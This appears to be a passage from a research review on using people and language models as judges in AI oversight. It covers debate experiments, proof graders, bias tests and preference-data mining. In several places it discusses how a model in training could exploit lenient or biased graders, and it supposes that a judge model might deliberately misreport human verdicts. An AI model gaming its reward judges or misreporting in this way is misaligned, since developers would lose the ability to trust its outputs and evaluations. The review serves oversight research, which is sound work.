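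Developers can't replace the human comparison with a second model either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear, and some of the "errors" may come from conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down.

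When a judge resembles the model it is judging, it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. The paper recommends measuring the error separately for each pairing of judge and judged model.

### People and models judging the same kind of debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports an early comparison of human and model judges. Only the debaters could read the science-fiction story being debated, though a tool confirmed whether their quotations were genuine. After a debate, people picked the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76% of the time. With a single adviser, the figures were 78% and 54%. Debate therefore raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for people and 22 for model judges, so a test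 with model judges alone would have overstated the benefit to people. The researchers had selected the 21 people from 30 candidates for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

These accuracies don't show whether people and models got the same questions wrong. If both had judged the same set, with error rates of 12% and 24%, they could have agreed on anywhere from 64% to 88% of the questions.

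The study of debates about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also measured agreement. It recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims, both without a persona and with one based on the participants' demographic details and beliefs.

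After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, the model without a persona 69.8%, and the model with one up to 78.5%. The model without a persona might look like an excellent stand-in, since it was as accurate as people to within a fraction of a point. But it gave the same verdict as the person only 67.9% of the time. The model with a persona was more accurate, yet it agreed slightly less often, at 66.1%. As each claim was either true or false, these figures are enough to work out the three-label table, assuming that they all describe the same set of judgements:

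| Share of judgements | Model without a persona | Model with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54% | 57% |
| Only the person wrong | 16% | 21% |
| Only the model wrong | 16% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 14% | 9% |

Adding a persona made the model more accurate but did not make it match the people it stood for more closely. If the model's errors were unrelated to a person's, their accuracies would lead them to agree 58% of the time without a persona and about 61% with one. Actual agreement was ten points higher than expected without a persona, but only about five points higher with one.

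The effect of the persona also varied with the person and the setting. In debates, the model agreed with sceptical participants 64.8% of the time when given a sceptical persona, compared with 70.4% without any persona. When judges heard a single adviser instead, personas raised overall agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The study concludes that persona-based judges could supervise advanced AI. The results support this for accuracy on these claims, but a developer who needs to know what sceptical people would decide should not rely on a sceptical persona.

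Carro and colleagues' results also show that a developer who tested only one model as a judge could have reached either conclusion about debate as a training method, depending on the model. Debate helped people, and it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use such judges as a direct source of rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answer after also reading a critic's argument.

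### Automatic proof graders

All three labels should be easiest to compare in mathematics, but most studies of proof graders, like the Open Proof Corpus, treat the human grade as the truth, so they have only two labels.

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) needed to grade thousands of AI answers to university-level problems, mostly proofs, for *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. Their grader has the model GPT-5.6-luna review each answer eight times with a reference solution, and accepts the answer only if no review reports a substantive error. Annotators with doctorates or similar qualifications checked the grader by labelling 600 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The grader agreed with them on 85.9% of answers, after weighting to match the full collection. Two people labelled a subset of 180 answers and agreed with each other on 89.4% of them.

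Fang and colleagues report that 8.7% of the answers the grader accepted were flawed and 18.1% of those it rejected were correct. Out of every 1,000 answers, the grader accepted 423, including 37 that people considered flawed, and rejected 577, including 104 that people considered correct. It therefore accepted about 7% of all flawed answers (the false acceptance rate) and rejected about 21% of all correct ones (the false rejection rate).

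Many of the false rejections came from a single dissenting review. When seven reviews passed an answer and one did not, people accepted the answer 68.4% of the time. The published figures are enough to estimate what would happen if seven favourable reviews sufficed:

| Rule for accepting an answer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reviews pass it | 7% | 21% | 86% |
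| At least seven pass it | 12% | 10% | 89% |

The more lenient rule would agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but it would accept flawed answers two thirds more often. A developer who chose the rule that agreed most often with people would get the grader that a model in training could exploit more easily.

Judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When both annotators rejected an answer, they named the same step as the first error only 52.8% of the time.

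Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, came closer to having all three labels. They created 48 flawed solutions by taking correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planting errors designed to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts graded the flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of κ that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. Under ordinary prompting, every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

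Much of the models' error was consistent. Given the reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. Taking the most common of 16 grades from the same model barely changed these averages, to 1.38 and 2.15, because repetition removes only random error. Ospanov and colleagues reduced the excess to 0.34 points for Gemini and 0.20 for Kimi by having the model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly rate how fair those grades were. This procedure requires a reference solution, so it can't be used for new mathematics.

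They also trained two smaller models on synthetic flawed proofs with assigned grades. On proofs made the same way, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for one model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the other. Training can evidently improve a grader, though both models remained well short of the experts.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports much more favourable results for ProofAutoGrader, a grader built by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 AI systems, the grader's average scores correlated with expert scores at 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced one. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

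Those correlations are based on averages over 30 problems, in which random errors on individual proofs largely cancel out. Correlation also doesn't detect constant leniency, so a grader who scored every proof exactly one point too high would still get a perfect 1. When Luong and colleagues asked models to sort single proofs into four categories, without a reference or guidelines, the best model was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. These models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but the two tests would still measure different things. Accurate averages are good enough for ranking AI systems, but a training algorithm rewards one answer at a time, so it depends on the individual verdicts.

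ProofAutoGrader is known to miss high-level logical errors and to mark down correct but unconventional solutions, among other failures. A model trained on its grades could learn to write proofs that look conventional, whether or not their logic is sound. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human checks, and they used human graders for their own main results. Their grader for short final answers has the simpler task of comparing an answer with a key, and it matched people on 791 of 800 answers.

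### Correcting a simulated judge's scores

The leniency can be extreme outside proofs. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then asked the same models to judge all of the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This leniency was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time.

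Voting made little difference. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught about a quarter of the invalid items, because all 14 judges missed them.

The researchers then tried to correct the totals statistically. The earlier formula for correcting an acceptance rate requires known error rates for the judge, but the researchers estimated those rates together with each writer's share of valid feedback. With 14 writers and 14 judges, they had 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns, and they used a regression to find the values that fit best.

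Acceptance rates alone can't show whether the writers are good or the judge is lenient. If a judge accepts 95% of the feedback, it may be that 95% is valid and the judge makes no mistakes, or that 80% is valid and the judge also accepts three quarters of the invalid feedback. Human labels for some writers' feedback resolve this. Without labels, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, the largest error for the sixth averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule.

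Like the simpler correction, the regression assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one writer to the next, which is doubtful when the writer is a model in training. It also corrects only the total and doesn't identify which accepted items are invalid, so it can't improve the rewards for individual answers.

AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a related method, a regression that predicts each grade from several factors, including whether a person or a model gave it. The weight on that factor estimates how much harsher or more lenient the model is than people, with an uncertainty range. Researchers can add factors to look for particular biases, such as a preference for long answers. The method measures bias relative to the human graders, so it would not detect a mistake that people and models share.

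### Whether to copy human mistakes

A simulated judge that supplies rewards should avoid any human mistakes that someone can identify, because training would reinforce them. For other uses, the judge should make the same mistakes people do. Researchers who want to know whether a debater could fool people need a judge that can be fooled by the same arguments. Predicting what a particular group would decide also requires a judge that shares that group's errors.

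The safety case by Buhl and colleagues treats any disagreement with the human judge as a possible error, so it adds the limit on human error to the limit on disagreement. For the COVID-19 debates, this is far too pessimistic. People were wrong on 29.9% of the judgements and the model with a persona disagreed with them on 33.9%, so the sum only guarantees an error rate below 64%. The model's actual error rate was about 22%, because in many of the disagreements the model was right and the person was wrong.

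The case for having a simulated judge copy people is stronger where no answer key exists, because researchers can't easily tell whether a departure from people's judgments is an improvement or a new fault. If the question is partly about what people value, their verdict may be part of what makes an answer right. A judge model might also misreport on purpose what people would decide, and good agreement with people in a test would not rule this out.

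As a compromise, developers could train the simulated judge on people's more careful judgements instead of their typical ones, using verdicts from panels or from people with plenty of time. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, the average score of all 14 characters was easier to predict than the score of one chosen at random (69.5% of the variation explained, against 57.5%). As with voting, shared biases would remain.

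On checkable items, the three labels also show how far to trust a simulated judge when it disagrees with people. In the COVID-19 debates, the model with a persona was right in about 62% of its disagreements with the person, and the model without one was right in about half. A developer could reasonably let the model with a persona overrule people on similar claims, though it would still be wrong in more than a third of those cases. A disagreement with the model without a persona is no evidence that the person was wrong, so it would be sensible to ask another person.

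## How known biases are tested without an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can't calculate a judge's error rate, but they can test for bias by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the verdict changes. Economists used this method when they sent employers identical résumés under different names. With an argument written by an AI, researchers keep the content fixed and change one feature, such as how confident the wording sounds.

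### Changing one feature

Suppose researchers have 400 arguments, each in a confident and a hedged version that make the same claims and cite the same evidence. They divide a pool of comparable judges at random so that nobody sees both versions of an argument, since anyone who did would probably notice and repeat the earlier verdict. One judge rules on each version:

| | Judge accepts hedged version | Judge rejects hedged version |
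|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts confident version | 180 | 70 |
| Judge rejects confident version | 30 | 120 |

Judges accept 250 of the 400 confident versions (62.5%) and 210 of the 400 hedged ones (52.5%), so confident wording raises acceptance by 10 percentage points. Of the 400 arguments, 300 get the same verdict in both versions, 70 are accepted only in the confident version, and 30 only in the hedged one, so the difference is (70 − 30) / 400.

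McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If wording made no difference, each of the 100 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way. We would expect about 50 in each direction, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations too many:

*z* = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

Chance would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 10,000 tests. The effect is plausibly between roughly 5 and 15 percentage points.

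The 100 changes may not all be due to wording, because two judges often disagree about identical text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for this when testing model judges. They send each original prompt twice and measure the share of verdicts that change. They then subtract this from the share that change when the feature changes, and call the difference the excess.

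If judges disagreed on 15% of the 400 arguments even with identical wording, chance would account for 60 changes. The excess over chance would be 40 changes, or 10% of the arguments, which equals the net effect. If they disagreed on only 5%, the excess would be 20%, twice the net effect. Confident wording would then be helping some arguments and hurting others, so the average would hide part of its influence.

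When a judge compares two answers, the test result also depends on which answer gets the added feature. A judge who likes citations makes more mistakes when an invented one supports the worse answer, and a judge who distrusts them makes more mistakes when it supports the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests, added padding only to the worse answer, so a judge who disliked padding looked unbiased.

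Researchers tested seven language models and eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. They added features, such as an invented citation, to either the better or the worse answer. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell from 66% to 41% when it was on the better one. Without an answer key, researchers don't know which answer is better, so they should add the feature to each answer in turn.

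### Order

Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest version of the test, because the wording of both answers stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 21% and 37% for two language models from 2024, but at most 6% for five from 2026. All eight decision models still had a clear order bias, even with a prompt to ignore the order. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which includes several older and smaller models, judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

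The usual remedy for a judge's bias towards the first answer is to ask in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of coming first, but doesn't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a model judge that picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgements on swapped pairs, so averaging its verdicts would produce a tie on almost every pair.

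*OSCAR* models order as an amount added to the judge's log odds of picking the better answer when that answer comes first, and subtracted when it comes second. Suppose a judge would pick the better answer 73% of the time without an order effect, which is log odds of 1. If the order effect is 4, the log odds are 5 when the better answer comes first and −3 when it comes second, so the judge picks it 99.3% and 4.7% of the time. The average across the two orders is 52%, barely better than chance.

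Studies of other judges also found that removing an order effect doesn't reliably improve verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the position of the possible scores in the judge's instructions. Balancing the positions improved agreement with people mainly when the judge already had a strong position bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the swap remedy made three models significantly less accurate, by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points, on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

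One early experiment with human judges tested the order of questions rather than the order of answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group to check answers for a list of errors before rating overall quality, and another group to rate quality only. The first group's quality ratings were more closely related to the errors. A developer can therefore change what people reward by changing the rating form.

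### Moving an advantage from one debater to the other

In a debate, researchers can give the same advantage first to one side and then to the other. Suppose debater A argues that a research plan is safe, debater B argues that it isn't, and the researchers suspect that speaking last helps. They run each debate in both orders, with different judges. If A wins 64% of debates when speaking last and 48% when B speaks last, A's average is 56%, and speaking last raises each debater's win rate 8 percentage points above their own average.

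The 56% combines the strength of A's case with any leaning judges have towards A's conclusion, and the swap can't separate the two. This limits what the design can show about training. Both debaters can learn to sound confident, so a bias towards confidence may largely cancel out between equally able opponents. But a bias towards "the plan is safe" helps only A, and swapping speaking order or style won't give B that advantage.

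The research project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* applies this design to human judges. The researchers assign the same type of argument to different sides and use a statistical model to estimate whether it consistently helps the side that uses it. They aimed to finish a first version by September 2026, but the project's page gives no results. UK AISI also lists experiments of this general kind as an open problem, asking how small changes in what people see affect methods such as debate.

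### Length

People often prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and model judges did so in 64.9%. Neither finding proves a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

*Judging the Judges* tests whether models prefer longer answers for their length or their content by comparing padded answers with the originals, and complete answers with cut-off ones. Every model usually preferred the complete answer to the cut-off one. Three models also preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the originals.

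In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests on people and models. They had a model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Rewriting can improve or damage a text in other ways, so they had the model rewrite each altered answer again without the added feature, and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

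The simulated judges' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly disfavoured the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models, which are simulated judges that score each answer, favoured them (+0.36). A developer who tested only the simulated judge would have wrongly inferred preferences that people mostly didn't have.

Even this careful procedure doesn't always keep the content fixed. In the researchers' own example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. Someone who prefers the longer version may simply want the extra detail.

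Newer model judges may no longer prefer longer answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five language models from 2026 penalised it strongly enough to reject better answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in 21 judges, but used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. Developers would be wise to test their own judge for bias both towards and against longer answers.

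### Confident tone

The clearest early evidence that confident wording affects people also comes from Hosking and colleagues. They told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers themselves checked a smaller sample as experts. After removing refusals to answer, they found:

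| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Experts found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as answers became more confident, while the experts found more. The gap between their error rates grew from about 5 percentage points to 22. The experts' rates are imprecise because each comes from only about 50 or 60 of the 300 answers they checked across these and two other styles.

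This experiment also shows that a paired test can mislead when the answers differ in more than tone. The models wrote new answers in each tone, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be false. Without the experts, a researcher might have concluded from the crowdworkers' figures that confident answers were more accurate. Rewriting finished answers in each tone would change the facts less, but someone would still have to check that every claim stayed the same.

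Tone also affects recent model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertive wording among 12 biases and found that even strong judges were still susceptible to several of them. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful), the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The language models from 2026 reacted to tone at least as much as those from 2024.

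Those figures probably overstate the effect of tone alone. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, so an emotional rewrite may have removed that advantage.

### Agreement with the judge's beliefs

Researchers can't easily change a judge's beliefs, but they can show the same arguments to people who already disagree, as the COVID-19 debate study did, or look for a pattern in preference data that developers have already collected.

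Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took the second approach. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. Each feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. A regression then found the weight for each feature that best predicted people's choices:

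log odds of preferring A = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 23 × score 23)

If two answers differ in only one feature, and its weight is 0.24, the answer with more of that feature has a 56% chance of being preferred instead of 50%. That was about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of preference, though truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

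Regression needs no new judges, but it adjusts only for features that someone has labelled. In the human preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. People were less favourable to jargon in the controlled pairs, perhaps because answers with jargon usually have other qualities that people like. Regression can be used to choose which features to test, but a paired experiment is better evidence that the feature itself changes verdicts.

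Sharma and colleagues also showed people well-written answers that endorsed or corrected a user's misconception. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These people were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment measured how well people resist convincing falsehoods rather than how much they like being agreed with.

Later work suggests that a general preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases in which the user was right, when a good answer should agree.

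In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the difference was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. But in Community Alignment, which recruits people from five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such invalid claims. The size of the bias depends on who is judging and what the researchers ask them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could separate valid from invalid claims only because a model had labelled them, and those labels amount to a partial answer key.

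Asking judges whether an answer seems biased would probably not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

For the safety case, judges should be tested separately for optimism about new safety schemes. Geoffrey Irving has remarked that people love to be optimistic that such schemes might work. He gave no data, but the concern is serious when AI systems do safety research and people judge the results. *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews biases that could affect decisions about AI safety, and possible remedies. A direct test would give two groups of judges the same experiment on a safety scheme, one with a favourable result and the other with an unfavourable result, and ask them to rate the method. If the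 judges who saw the unfavourable result found more flaws, they would be judging the method by its result.

### Apparent authority

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether signs of authority sway judges. As Lukassen and colleagues report, invented references and attractive formatting influenced both people and models.

The more recent decision models mostly penalized answers with invented citations, whereas earlier judges favored answers with references. The penalty may be sensible, since some of the citations were implausible. Only a test with real citations could show whether these models penalize only invented citations or all citations.

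Changing only the name attached to a text avoids this problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when researchers attributed an identical text to different sources. The judges were language models, so the result doesn't show how strongly a name would influence people.

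### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull an estimate towards it. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, anchoring also occurs in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, and persists despite expertise and incentives to be accurate.

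Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight model judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers told the judges that the text was a revision and gave them a previous score, chosen at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points.

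The number itself may not have caused the drop. In one detailed test of GPT-4.1, a previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas the two numbers on the wheel produced very different estimates. But on another text, each extra point in the previous score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The prompt also included an attempt number, so a cleaner test would change only the previous score, replacing it with an irrelevant number.

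Warning models to disregard earlier verdicts had mixed results. When GPT-4.1 classified business messages that already had human labels, seeing a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Telling it to disregard the label removed the average loss. The same kind of warning did not reduce the drop in numerical scores on the text used to test it. Hiding earlier verdicts from both human and model judges is simpler and more reliable.

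### What a positive result leaves open

Changing the wording changed the verdict on 100 of the 400 arguments. If both versions of an argument have the same content, they deserve the same verdict, so at least one verdict in each of these 100 pairs is wrong. As with disagreements about a proof, this gives a lower limit on error, here 12.5% of the 800 verdicts, but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Confident wording may have led judges to accept bad arguments, in which case they need to be stricter with confident arguments. Or hedging may have led them to reject good ones, in which case they need to be more lenient with hedged arguments.

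The changed feature may also be legitimate evidence. UK AISI notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone and confidence, even in a field they don't know. If confident arguments are usually right more often than hedged ones, a judge who can't follow the details has reason to favour them. In these tests, confidence no longer indicates which argument is right because the experimenters write both versions, but the judges can't know this. A previous score is also normally informative, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters.

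Correcting a judge for a feature such as length can make the judge worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which corrections for length lowered a simulated judge's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

In training, however, a useful cue may stop being useful. If the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right, its tone no longer indicates whether it is right. A developer may therefore reasonably remove a cue from training even if it would be sensible to use elsewhere.

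### What a negative result leaves open

If the 100 changed verdicts had split 50–50, the estimated effect would be zero, but the plausible range would still run from about −5 to +5 percentage points. That range includes effects that a model in training could exploit, such as one of 3 points. A zero average could also hide opposite effects on different kinds of argument, so researchers should report the excess as well as the net effect.

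Comparing only accept-or-reject verdicts can also miss smaller shifts. For several features, Lukassen and colleagues found that on 19% to 24% of prompts, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points but its verdict stayed the same. If developers use that probability as the reward, the shift affects training even when the verdict doesn't change.

Some biases may appear only when features are combined. A confident tone and an invented citation might each have no effect alone but persuade judges together. Six features that can each be present or absent give 64 possible versions of an argument, and changing one feature at a time from a baseline covers only seven of them.

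A test can cover more combinations, but controlling what each version contains is hard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 user messages covering 210 combinations of topic, persuasive tactic, stakes and openness to disagreement. Two other models checked a sample without seeing the labels, and both identified the intended tactic as the main one in only 23.3% of those messages.

Training pressure is even harder to reproduce. In Lukassen and colleagues' test of emotional tone, some rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict and others changed almost none. The average effect of those rewrites does little to predict what would happen if a model learned to produce the most effective ones. The general reason, given in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that optimisation concentrates mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

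Correcting for one bias can also make others stronger. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the features most likely to gain influence when developers correct for length. A developer who removes one bias should therefore repeat the tests for other biases on the trained model's new answers. These tests still cover only biases that someone has already identified.

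### Checking that verdicts look roughly reasonable

For questions without an answer key, Buhl and colleagues also suggested checking whether judges' verdicts look roughly reasonable. This can reveal gross failures, such as a judge who approves empty answers or a form that records "accept" as "reject", but it is much less likely to reveal the biases described in this section.

Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. People rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. Someone checking only whether the overall ratings were reasonable would have missed this.

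A biased verdict can also be defensible on its own. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, added features changed 30% of the verdicts in which a decision model had less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those in which it had more than 90%. When a case is close, a reviewer could find either verdict reasonable. A reviewer who read the 70 arguments that judges accepted only in confident wording might not object to any of the acceptances, even though the imbalance across all 400 pairs is clear. The reviewer might also find the confident versions more convincing, for the same reason the judges did.

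Reviewers can strengthen the check by reaching their own verdicts before they see the judge's. A reply in the discussion of UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests that they could also take more time and bring in more expertise. Disagreement between the quick and careful verdicts would give a rough estimate of the judge's error, but would miss any mistake the careful reviewers also made.

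## How to look for biases nobody has named

Tests for specific biases can miss the ones nobody has thought to test for. Buhl and colleagues concede in their safety case that after such tests "there might still be biases we are unaware of".

Researchers can look for unnamed biases by searching past verdicts for patterns, rewarding an opponent for fooling the judge, or comparing quick verdicts with more careful ones. They can also estimate how many biases their searches have missed.

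### Mining verdicts for patterns

When people choose between two answers thousands of times, their consistent preferences show up in the data, even if nobody thought to look for them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for these preferences automatically.

The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the differences as combinations of 32 features, with about four active in any one pair. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". A second model uses that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't match it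 better than chance. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues ran this on seven collections of preferences. In Chatbot Arena, the strongest effect was that refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the examples and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a simulated judge on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities didn't get worse.

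The descriptions can mislead, though. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A simulated judge trained on these choices might still learn to mark down answers that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

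The method also gives a rough idea of how much remains unnamed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the named features scored 0.672 at predicting people's choices. A reward model, which can use any pattern in the text but doesn't show which patterns its predictions rest on, scored 0.766. So people's choices contain regularities that the named features don't capture. Some of these will be good reasons for preferring an answer, and some may be biases.

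Movva and colleagues point out that their features only correlate with choices. The data can show a preference for a feature only when the two answers in a pair differ in it, so the method can't detect a preference for a trick that no model has yet tried. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The preferences they were looking for may or may not be errors.

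To study a judge's errors, researchers could apply the same steps to outputs whose correctness can be checked, keeping only the incorrect ones. If a judge accepted 100 of 400 flawed proofs, they would look for features that distinguish those 100 from the other 300. Correctness can't explain the difference, because every proof is flawed. But if they run independent tests on 32 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. So they need to test each candidate feature on new proofs, then vary it in a paired experiment to see whether it changes verdicts.

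Another approach starts from reasons instead of data. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) has a language model suggest why someone might choose each option, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. People can confirm or edit what the system infers about them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these edits improved predictions of people's later choices. But for answers written by language models, the 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between options. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's choice, but the dimensions alone can't show whether it is.

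This approach is less suited to finding biases, because it favours sensible explanations. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, presumably for its small classes and not because it comes first in the alphabet. Someone looking for biases would want to keep alphabetical order on the list of possible explanations. People might also delete a correct inference about themselves because they don't believe such a factor would sway them.

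### Paying an opponent to fool the judge

Past data contains only tricks that somebody has already used, but an opponent who gains by fooling the judge has a reason to invent new ones.

A team at OpenAI tried this with people in the second half of 2019 (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Two debaters who understood a question well stood in for advanced AI systems. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The judge knew less than either debater. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

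The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Whenever a debate failed, they worked out how the dishonest debater had won, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried again.

In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters won by being evasive. They ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down misleadingly, then made only true claims within that framework.

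The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims, and the opponent raised objections. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the last round decided the whole debate. The new format made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous wording.

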